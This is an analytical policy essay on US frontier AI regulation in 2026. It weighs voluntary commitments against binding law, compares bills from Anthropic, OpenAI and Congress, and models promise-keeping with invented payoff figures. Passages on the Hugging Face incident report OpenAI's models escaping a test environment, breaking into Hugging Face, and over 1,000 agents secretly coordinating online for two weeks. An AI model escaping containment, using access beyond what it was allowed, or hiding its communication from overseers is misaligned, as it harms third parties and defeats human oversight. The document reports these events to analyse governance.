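Voluntary reviews could gradually become mandatory in practice. A company that wants government contracts, or fears angering officials, finds it hard to refuse a "voluntary" review. Once its main rivals take part, releasing a model without one looks reckless. Officials might then ask for changes, and companies might begin to wait for approval. Freedom Bunker reported that in August Sacks called a related plan for outside testing a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

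He had some reason to worry. Kevin Hassett, a senior Trump adviser, had suggested a system like the one for approving drugs. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the administration's "brief flirtation" with licensing. By autumn, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

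The other half of the argument is that regulation would favor large companies. Perault points out that they can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while startups can't. A separate a16z guide to liability makes the same point about the cost of audits and compulsory disclosures. Large companies could also help shape the rules, a problem known as regulatory capture. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing capture through "fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

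Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules could include thresholds to protect startups. Such thresholds would address much of the worry about cost, since few startups can afford to train a frontier model. Critics also argue that the government can act like a licensing authority without a licensing law. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for frontier AI, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A statute could at least state the criteria and give companies a right of appeal.

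Sacks's side can point to the safeguards in the June order, including its clause against compulsory licensing. He helped secure the 30-day limit and keep the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). But a later president could revoke the order, and Congress could pass a licensing law despite it. Sacks's argument also weakens his own side's case, because if voluntary reviews tend to become compulsory, they are not a stable alternative to regulation.

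### What would count against this view

If self-interest is enough to make companies keep their promises, they should keep them even when that means delaying a launch or losing a lead over a rival. Anthropic's six-week delay is modest evidence that they sometimes will. Repeated cases of companies skipping promised tests to beat a competitor, without losing customers or facing lawsuits, would be strong evidence against this view.

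Sacks proposed his own test, writing that if Anthropic and OpenAI did not slow down, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But Schumer would predict the same result from companies that sincerely wanted to slow down but feared their rivals, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The claim about existing law would fail if a model contributed to a serious harm that no agency had the power to prevent and no court could remedy. An attack by someone beyond the reach of American courts, using a model whose developer had broken no law, would be a clear example, but it would reveal the gap in the law only after the harm was done.

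The arguments about delay and small companies are easier to test. California's SB 53, a transparency law for AI developers, took effect in 2026. The case against light binding rules will look much weaker if developers comply without slowing their releases and new companies keep entering the market. It would look stronger if compliance delayed releases or drove small developers out. Neither result would settle whether a full licensing system could work, because SB 53 requires much less of companies.

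## The case that commitments should lead to law

Some people hope that voluntary reviews will become compulsory, as David Sacks fears. They see a voluntary commitment as a draft rule that companies try out before Congress makes some version of it binding on everyone. The Biden White House treated the 2023 commitments this way when it announced them with plans for an executive order and legislation. It had also consulted 20 other governments about the commitments, which were meant to support the G7's work on shared principles for governing AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft now ask for binding rules, but they differ on how much power the government should have.

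### How a promise becomes a law

A company first tries a safety practice, perhaps because it promised to. Officials and outside experts watch what the practice costs and whether it catches any problems. If it works, other companies copy it, and an agency or standards body writes down a common version. Congress or a state legislature then makes that version compulsory, including for companies that never promised anything. A statute could cover xAI, for example, which never signed the 2023 commitments.

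Public reporting has already moved most of the way from voluntary commitment to law. In 2023 companies promised to publish their safety evaluations, but each could decide how much detail to give. By June 2026, California and New York required frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

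OpenAI wants states to work out common rules and Congress to then adopt them for the whole country, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The minimum requirements in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) include three of the 2023 promises: testing for severe risks, publishing reports and protecting unreleased model weights. OpenAI would add annual independent audits, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and penalties. The list does not include watermarking or research on societal risks, although OpenAI (2026) supported rules on labelling AI-generated audio and video in a separate policy agenda the next day.

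Some evidence suggests that legislatures prefer rules that companies have already tried. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments through June 2026, found that the most ambitious state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. But a law that copies industry practice changes little for the companies that already follow it. Its main effects are to stop those companies from dropping the practice and to make the others adopt it.

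Amodei also argued for starting with voluntary commitments because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. In a September 2026 essay, he said companies should set standards together while Congress worked. He wanted outside evaluators inside each frontier company to check that it followed its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such evaluators would also help with the weakest part of the process, which is that officials can't learn much from company practices they can't see.

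### Responsive regulation

*Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory of how self-regulation and law can work together. It pictures a regulator's options as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion. If the company won't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then criminal prosecution, and at the top takes away the company's licence. The regulator moves back down when the company starts to cooperate. Most cases stay near the base because companies know they could face harsher penalties.

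Ayres and Braithwaite drew a similar pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the bottom and detailed government rules at the top. They put "enforced self-regulation" in between, where each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and the company faces punishment for breaking them. California's SB 53 is fairly close to this, since it requires large developers to write a safety framework and follow it.

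On this theory, self-regulation works because companies expect something worse if it fails. Penalties should also rise gradually, because a regulator with only drastic penalties will struggle to convince companies that it would use them over a minor breach.

The federal government has had plenty of ways to persuade AI companies, but very few tools in the middle of the pyramid. In June 2026 it went almost straight to the top, using export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained the next month of "regulation without transparent or complete rules", according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026). A company can't easily avoid a sanction if it doesn't know what would trigger it.

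### What Anthropic asks for

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic argued that transparency was no longer enough. It wanted the government to be able to block dangerous deployments and fine companies in proportion to their global revenue. The rules would apply only to developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, and only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order.

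On 16 October, Politico published details of a more cautious proposal from Anthropic, a draft bill the company had been showing to a few congressional offices. The draft invited comparison with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. That act would let a new Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess AI companies. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

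Under Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill, evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it, and Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

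The bar for blocking a model was high. The government would have to show an imminent and foreseeable danger that the model would cause over $1 billion in losses, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that the government could not act if a model seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that fraud would not count. The law firm Baker Botts noted that none of the incidents the leading developers had recently disclosed had caused harm on that scale. The government might still have used the power, because a judge could act on the risk before any harm occurred.

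The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In June Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as its own framework. The draft is arguably weaker, because the framework would have let the government block models that posed a "significant" risk of catastrophe, while the draft would let it do so only if the risk was imminent.

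Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave the government almost no power to write further rules and a weaker emergency shutdown power. He thought the draft was better on auditors' access to information. He also saw a respectable reason to limit the government's powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had reason to fear this, because it had lost its Pentagon business in February and access to its own best models in June. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Bullock, was much harsher. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he accused the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety.

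Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He promised to revise the section on state laws, partly to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that some of Amodei's newer ideas were not ready to turn into legislative language.

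Amodei went further on 30 November, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed a law for frontier companies with five parts, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* sets out in Spanish:

- Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment (whether it does what its developers intend), monitoring and security when they began training it or using it internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
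- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors have.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
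- Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. An agency such as CAISI would choose the thresholds, and Amodei suggested no values.

Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he did not want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He reasoned that a single company that broke the rules could endanger the public.

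The waiting period shows how a company's practice can become a proposal for law. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei asked Congress for a wait at least four times as long. That difference makes sense if Anthropic would fall behind its competitors by waiting alone, but it also means that nobody has tried the version he wants to make compulsory.

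Mowshowitz supported independent audits of the risk assessments but doubted that they would constrain companies. He couldn't see how to specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, thought the whole plan was too weak. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026).

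### What OpenAI and Microsoft ask for

In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings along with its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in the statute, the developer could release the model without penalty.

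OpenAI called for regulation more forcefully in September, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted a legal duty to monitor models for misaligned behaviour, and prompt written notice to any organisation whose systems a model broke into during development. Voluntary industry standards would complement the law without replacing it. In November he also called for ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems, a power that OpenAI's June blueprint would not have given CAISI.

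In May 2023, two months before the White House commitments, Microsoft's Brad Smith was already calling for a new federal agency and licences for the most powerful AI tools, according to The Seattle Times' *Microsoft calls for a new U.S. agency and licensing for AI*. That September he told a Senate subcommittee that a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which included licensing by an independent body, was "a strong and positive step". His written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), praised the framework for combining public protection with support for innovation.

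Smith has not always sounded so keen on legislation. In February 2026 he said AI companies didn't need laws to do the right thing on child safety and the future of work, according to Hersey (2026) in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*. By October he was complaining that washing machines faced more safety rules than AI. ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules* reports that he asked for kill switches, a legal duty to report incidents and inform victims, and evaluation by independent government bodies. He thought Britain was best placed to lead on such standards, but Congress would still have to make American companies follow them.

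The main proposals differ most over who could stop a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Who would examine models or companies? | Who could stop a model? | What would happen to state safety laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed independent organisations | The commerce secretary | Federal law would override some |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI, certified assessors and independent auditors | The developer | Federal law would override those on the same frontier risks |
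| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Federal law would override some |
| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Regulators | States could go further in most areas |

### Do the companies want rules that suit themselves?

Sacks accuses this group of regulatory capture. The "DMV for AI" he attacked in August was a plan for an AI version of FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. He attributed the plan to Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and, according to Freedom Bunker, called the self-regulation part a "fig leaf" for a new agency that would test and approve models. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, similarly argued that leading companies would write the rules and then keep others out.

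Jack Clark answers that thresholds can protect startups. That is less convincing for a fast-growing rival about to cross Anthropic's $500 million threshold, though a company of that size can probably afford an audit.

Trump unintentionally defended the companies when he asked who had ever seen industry leaders call for regulation that could bankrupt them. Rules that could ruin Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to be a plot to protect them. Companies have also wanted regulation before for reasons the public shared. Airline leaders in the 1920s sought federal oversight because fatal accidents were holding back their business, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, according to Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*.

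But incumbents can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence for this worry than for Sacks's, because its high threshold and court requirement would protect Anthropic from the government more than from startups. Ayres and Braithwaite, who also worried about capture, proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to take enforcement action themselves. Publishing CAISI's findings, as OpenAI suggests, would provide some of the information, but a seat in negotiations and enforcement rights would be much bigger concessions.

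### Supporting law but opposing the bill

A company can support regulation in general while opposing bills that would bind it. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill included the kind of shutdown capability that Lehane now wants (Jolyen, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* accused the company of proposing ideas it had helped defeat in California. OpenAI also promotes state laws as a route to federal ones, but its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a political group that wants to pre-empt state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

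Lehane responds that OpenAI reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. In September the company endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on AI auditors. It had previously lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The endorsements came late, after all four bills had passed the legislature, but the governor could still have vetoed them.

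Someone who wants strong AI regulation could reasonably oppose a particular bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it net-negative as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

A better test is whether a company will back a complete bill that would constrain it while the outcome is still in doubt. OpenAI has only partly passed this test at the federal level. It supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, a spokesperson told CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Anthropic circulated a weaker alternative, and Smith's clearest endorsement in 2023 was for a framework that was not yet a bill.

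Supporting a strong federal law also carries fairly little risk for companies while Trump can veto it. Democrats will control both chambers in January 2027, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, which an AI bill may get, but overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. The companies' lobbying will be better evidence of whether they support such a law if a bill gets close to those numbers.

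## The case that only binding rules will do

Some supporters of regulation don't want to wait for voluntary commitments to become law, because they doubt that a company will keep a promise when it most wants to break it. Representative Greg Casar made this point in September 2026, when he and Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", he said, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He exaggerated slightly, since brokers partly regulate themselves through FINRA.

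The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded to the first voluntary commitments within days. In EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), deputy director Caitriona Fitzgerald said the commitments were "not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules.

People who share this view mainly argue that voluntary promises are too vague to break, that nobody outside a company can check whether it keeps them, that a company that keeps them is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, and that they don't cover companies that never sign.

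### Promises too vague to break

A promise to give a risk "significant attention", as in the 2023 commitments, is hard to break. Promises to stop sound firmer, and Sanders and Casar listed three of them in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if they could no longer operate their technology safely. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling" of its models or delay releasing them if they outpaced its safeguards. But each company decides for itself whether its condition for stopping has been met.

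OpenAI faced this decision in July 2026, after its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policies, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. However, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI may have been keeping its promise, or it may have paused for other reasons. The sponsors' claim that none of the three companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their words therefore seems too strong, but outsiders can't easily refute it.

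A statute could use equally vague words, but a court would decide what they meant, and the company would have to defend its interpretation to someone who didn't work for it.

### Nobody outside can check

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. If the models had misbehaved only on OpenAI's computers, the public would probably have learned about it only if OpenAI had noticed and chosen to disclose it.

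A company can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had found a way onto the internet and were coordinating by secret messages. During those two weeks, a promise to publish safety information would not have helped, and neither would a law that only required reports. People who worry most about this problem tend to want inspectors inside the companies, although inspectors could miss things too.

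### When breaking a promise pays

A company might break a promise even if it expects to suffer for it. Suppose a company has promised to finish a set of safety tests before releasing a model, and the delay would cost it $100 million. If it skips the tests, there is a 50% chance that outsiders find out, in which case the damage to its reputation costs it $150 million. These figures are invented, but with them the expected cost of breaking the promise is half of $150 million, or $75 million. That is less than the $100 million cost of keeping it, so the company skips the tests.

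Now suppose Congress adds a $100 million penalty for companies that get caught. If the company broke its promise, it would lose $250 million half the time. That raises the expected cost to $125 million, so keeping the promise becomes cheaper than breaking it.

In general, keeping the promise pays when

*p* × (*R* + *F*) > *C*

where *p* is the chance that outsiders discover the breach, *R* is the cost to the company's reputation, *F* is the penalty and *C* is the cost of keeping the promise. The table tries some other values, with *C* fixed at $100 million.

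| Situation (invented figures) | Chance of discovery | Reputational cost | Penalty | Expected cost of breaking the promise | Does keeping it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise alone | 50% | $150m | None | $75m | No |
| Promise with a penalty | 50% | $150m | $100m | $125m | Yes |
| Promise with good auditors | 80% | $150m | None | $120m | Yes |
| Penalty with poor detection | 30% | $150m | $100m | $75m | No |

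Good auditors can give companies enough reason to keep a promise without any penalty, as long as the public cares about what the auditors find. A penalty that works when outsiders catch half of all breaches fails when they catch fewer than a third. A law with large fines and no inspectors could therefore leave companies with much the same incentives as before.

Nobody knows the real values, and in the model, the company cares only about money. If the company's leaders also fear causing a disaster, a smaller penalty would be enough.

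### Two companies waiting for each other

How much a company loses by keeping a promise also depends on what its competitors do. Suppose companies A and B can each hold back or race ahead. The next table, whose figures are also invented, shows what each would gain or lose compared with what would happen if both raced.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gains $50m, B gains $50m | A loses $100m, B gains $30m |
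| **A races** | A gains $30m, B loses $100m | Neither gains or loses |

Each company would hold back if it knew the other would, because it would then make $50 million instead of the $30 million it would make by racing. But a company that holds back alone loses $100 million. If *q* is the chance that B holds back, then A can expect 50*q* − 100(1 − *q*) from holding back and 30*q* from racing, in millions of dollars. Holding back is better only if *q* is greater than five-sixths, or about 83%, so two companies that would both prefer to slow down could easily end up racing.

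With an expected penalty of $40 million for racing, A would need to be only 50% confident that B would hold back. A would also be more confident of this, because B would face the same penalty. If the expected penalty were more than $100 million, A would do better to hold back whatever B did.

Axios describes the AI companies as being in a "classic prisoner's dilemma", which is a slightly different problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back, as would happen here if racing alone earned $80 million rather than $30 million. Companies that are only waiting for each other might keep a voluntary agreement if someone they trusted verified it, but companies in a true prisoner's dilemma would need penalties as well.

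### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that automation. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* includes the full text.

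The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). By 2 August there were 1,324, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. According to an early count quoted by Zvi, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Most employees did not sign, but a much larger share of the best-known researchers did.

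This is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure that the two-company model describes, but weaker evidence for binding rules. The signatories did not ask for a statute, or for anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one. Experts told her that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. A company can also use the claim that it can't slow down alone as an excuse for not slowing down.

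The signatories disagreed about what should come next. In comments that Zvi collected from signatories at OpenAI, Leo Gao wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down", and Micah Carroll thought that even an indefinite ban might soon be necessary. Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Another signatory was "not in favor of stopping". Jason Wolfe wanted to start with more transparency about training and internal use, since the public can't make decisions about the pace of AI without that information.

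Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter was too soft. He complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of companies being hacked when some signatories had human extinction in mind.

### Companies that never sign

Mowshowitz pointed out that xAI was missing from the letter. The company had also stayed out of the 2023 commitments, and it reached a testing agreement with CAISI nearly three years after the first companies made their promises to Biden.

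A company that stays out of a voluntary agreement can also weaken the promises of those that sign. Signatories have to worry about their most reckless competitor, and if it has promised nothing, they have little reason to expect it to hold back. A new company can create the same problem years after its rivals have signed.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

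It would also pause work on advanced AI, which the House bill generally defines as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In June, Anthropic had proposed the same threshold for much milder rules. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, they would submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment.

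The sponsors also want to ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions, Roll Call reported.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. Penalties this large could deter a company even if it thought it was unlikely to be caught. But Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about drastic penalties applies here, because a court or official may hesitate to destroy a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The department could also take milder steps, such as ordering a company to modify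 a system or disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Some AI company employees support Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported both statements and said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

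The bill was still in committee in November. By then Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought this narrower bill might attract some Republicans, and it would probably also have a better chance of surviving Trump's veto.

### From audits to a ban

Many people who want binding rules think the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence goes too far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, has wanted a federal AI agency since at least 2023 and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary. But he opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) because its ban was permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously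 but wanted "a more measured approach".

Mowshowitz would require companies to meet standards for transparency, testing and safety, and make any company that failed to meet them pause its frontier training until it did. An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. More than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

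Legislators who have passed binding rules sometimes turn to voluntary action too. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on developers to slow down together. They wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. They apparently did not think their own laws were enough, or that new ones would arrive in time.

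*Coordinated Pausing*, published by GovAI, proposes ways for AI companies to stop development together. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for pausing, but it doesn't show how many of those experts wanted a law requiring it.

### What Republican voters told a pollster

The Future of Life Institute also sponsored a poll of Republican voters, which it released on 22 May 2026, the day after Trump postponed his order on voluntary testing. It found that 79% favoured the government testing AI models for safety before release, and 87% favoured giving it the power to block models that posed a national security threat, according to Kahn.

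Only the question about blocking releases clearly concerns a binding power. Someone could favour government testing and still accept CAISI's voluntary agreements. The blocking question also asks people to assume that a model is a threat, which may be why it got more support. Kahn does not give the exact wording or the sample size, and the poll's sponsor campaigns for strict regulation. Still, margins this large are hard to explain by wording alone, and they come from voters whose party usually opposes regulation. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before release.

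Neither result measures how much delay or lost business voters would accept. They also don't show support for a ban on superintelligence, which is a much bigger step than testing.

### Replies

Sacks's argument that customers and lawsuits already discipline companies depends on how large *R* and *p* are. In the invented example, a reputational cost above $200 million would make the promise worth keeping without any penalty. A company that sells AI to banks and hospitals may well have that much to lose. But customers mostly punish failures that affect them. A business that uses a model to write software has little reason to drop it because the developer skipped a test for biological weapons, so reputation is probably the weakest deterrent against the risks that worry this camp most.

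Laws can be vague too, as the Sanders and Casar bill shows. It defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first on its list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' press release said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems that frontier companies already have. The libertarian magazine also points out that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, although Casar cited it when asked how his narrower ban would work. A vague criminal law may frighten people away from harmless work, whereas the problem with a vague promise is that it lets a company do too little. Better drafting could fix much of this, and the problem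 is smaller for a law that requires audits than for one that sends people to prison.

A regulator could also be incompetent or serve the president's political interests. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative commentary, cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak, though it admits these don't prove an AI regulator would fail. Its objection about politics is more serious, because a cabinet department would decide which advanced systems could go ahead. But the Trump administration restricted frontier models for part of the summer of 2026 with few published rules and no such department. A narrow statute with clear criteria might give officials less room for favouritism than they have now.

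The hardest objection to answer is that an American law does not bind foreign developers. If company B in the two-company example were Chinese, a US penalty would fall only on A. The penalty could force A to hold back while B raced, which is A's worst outcome. Axios notes that American companies and officials already fear this, as Chinese models with downloadable weights catch up with American ones.

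Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. But the American pause would not depend on one, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to this. Voluntary commitments by American companies don't bind Chinese ones either, so the objection applies to any restraint that slows American companies, whether voluntary or required by law. It is a serious problem for a pause that could last years, but a much smaller one for an audit that takes a few weeks.

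## Whether companies have kept their promises

Opponents of voluntary commitments predict that companies will drop promises that become expensive to keep. The record since 2023 partly supports this prediction. Most of the leading developers can show that they did much of what they promised the White House, but several have rewritten the safety promises that would have been most expensive to keep.

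### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues conducted the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments, scoring all 16 signatories on public evidence up to 31 December 2024. They asked 30 yes-or-no questions about each company, including whether it had an insider threat programme and whether it offered bounties for flaws in its AI systems.

Two researchers separately scored every question using only what each company had published about itself, such as technical reports, model cards and blog posts. They excluded leaks and press coverage, so a company could raise its score just by publishing more. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. This is decent agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, but they still disagreed about whether a company had kept its word on about a quarter of the questions.

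The average score was 53.3%, although Wang and colleagues give 52% in the abstract of the published version. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). IBM's 53.3% matched the average. Apple scored lowest, with four points (13.3%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Scores also varied a lot between commitments.

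| Commitment | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Half the companies make no image or audio models and got full marks by default |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
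| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
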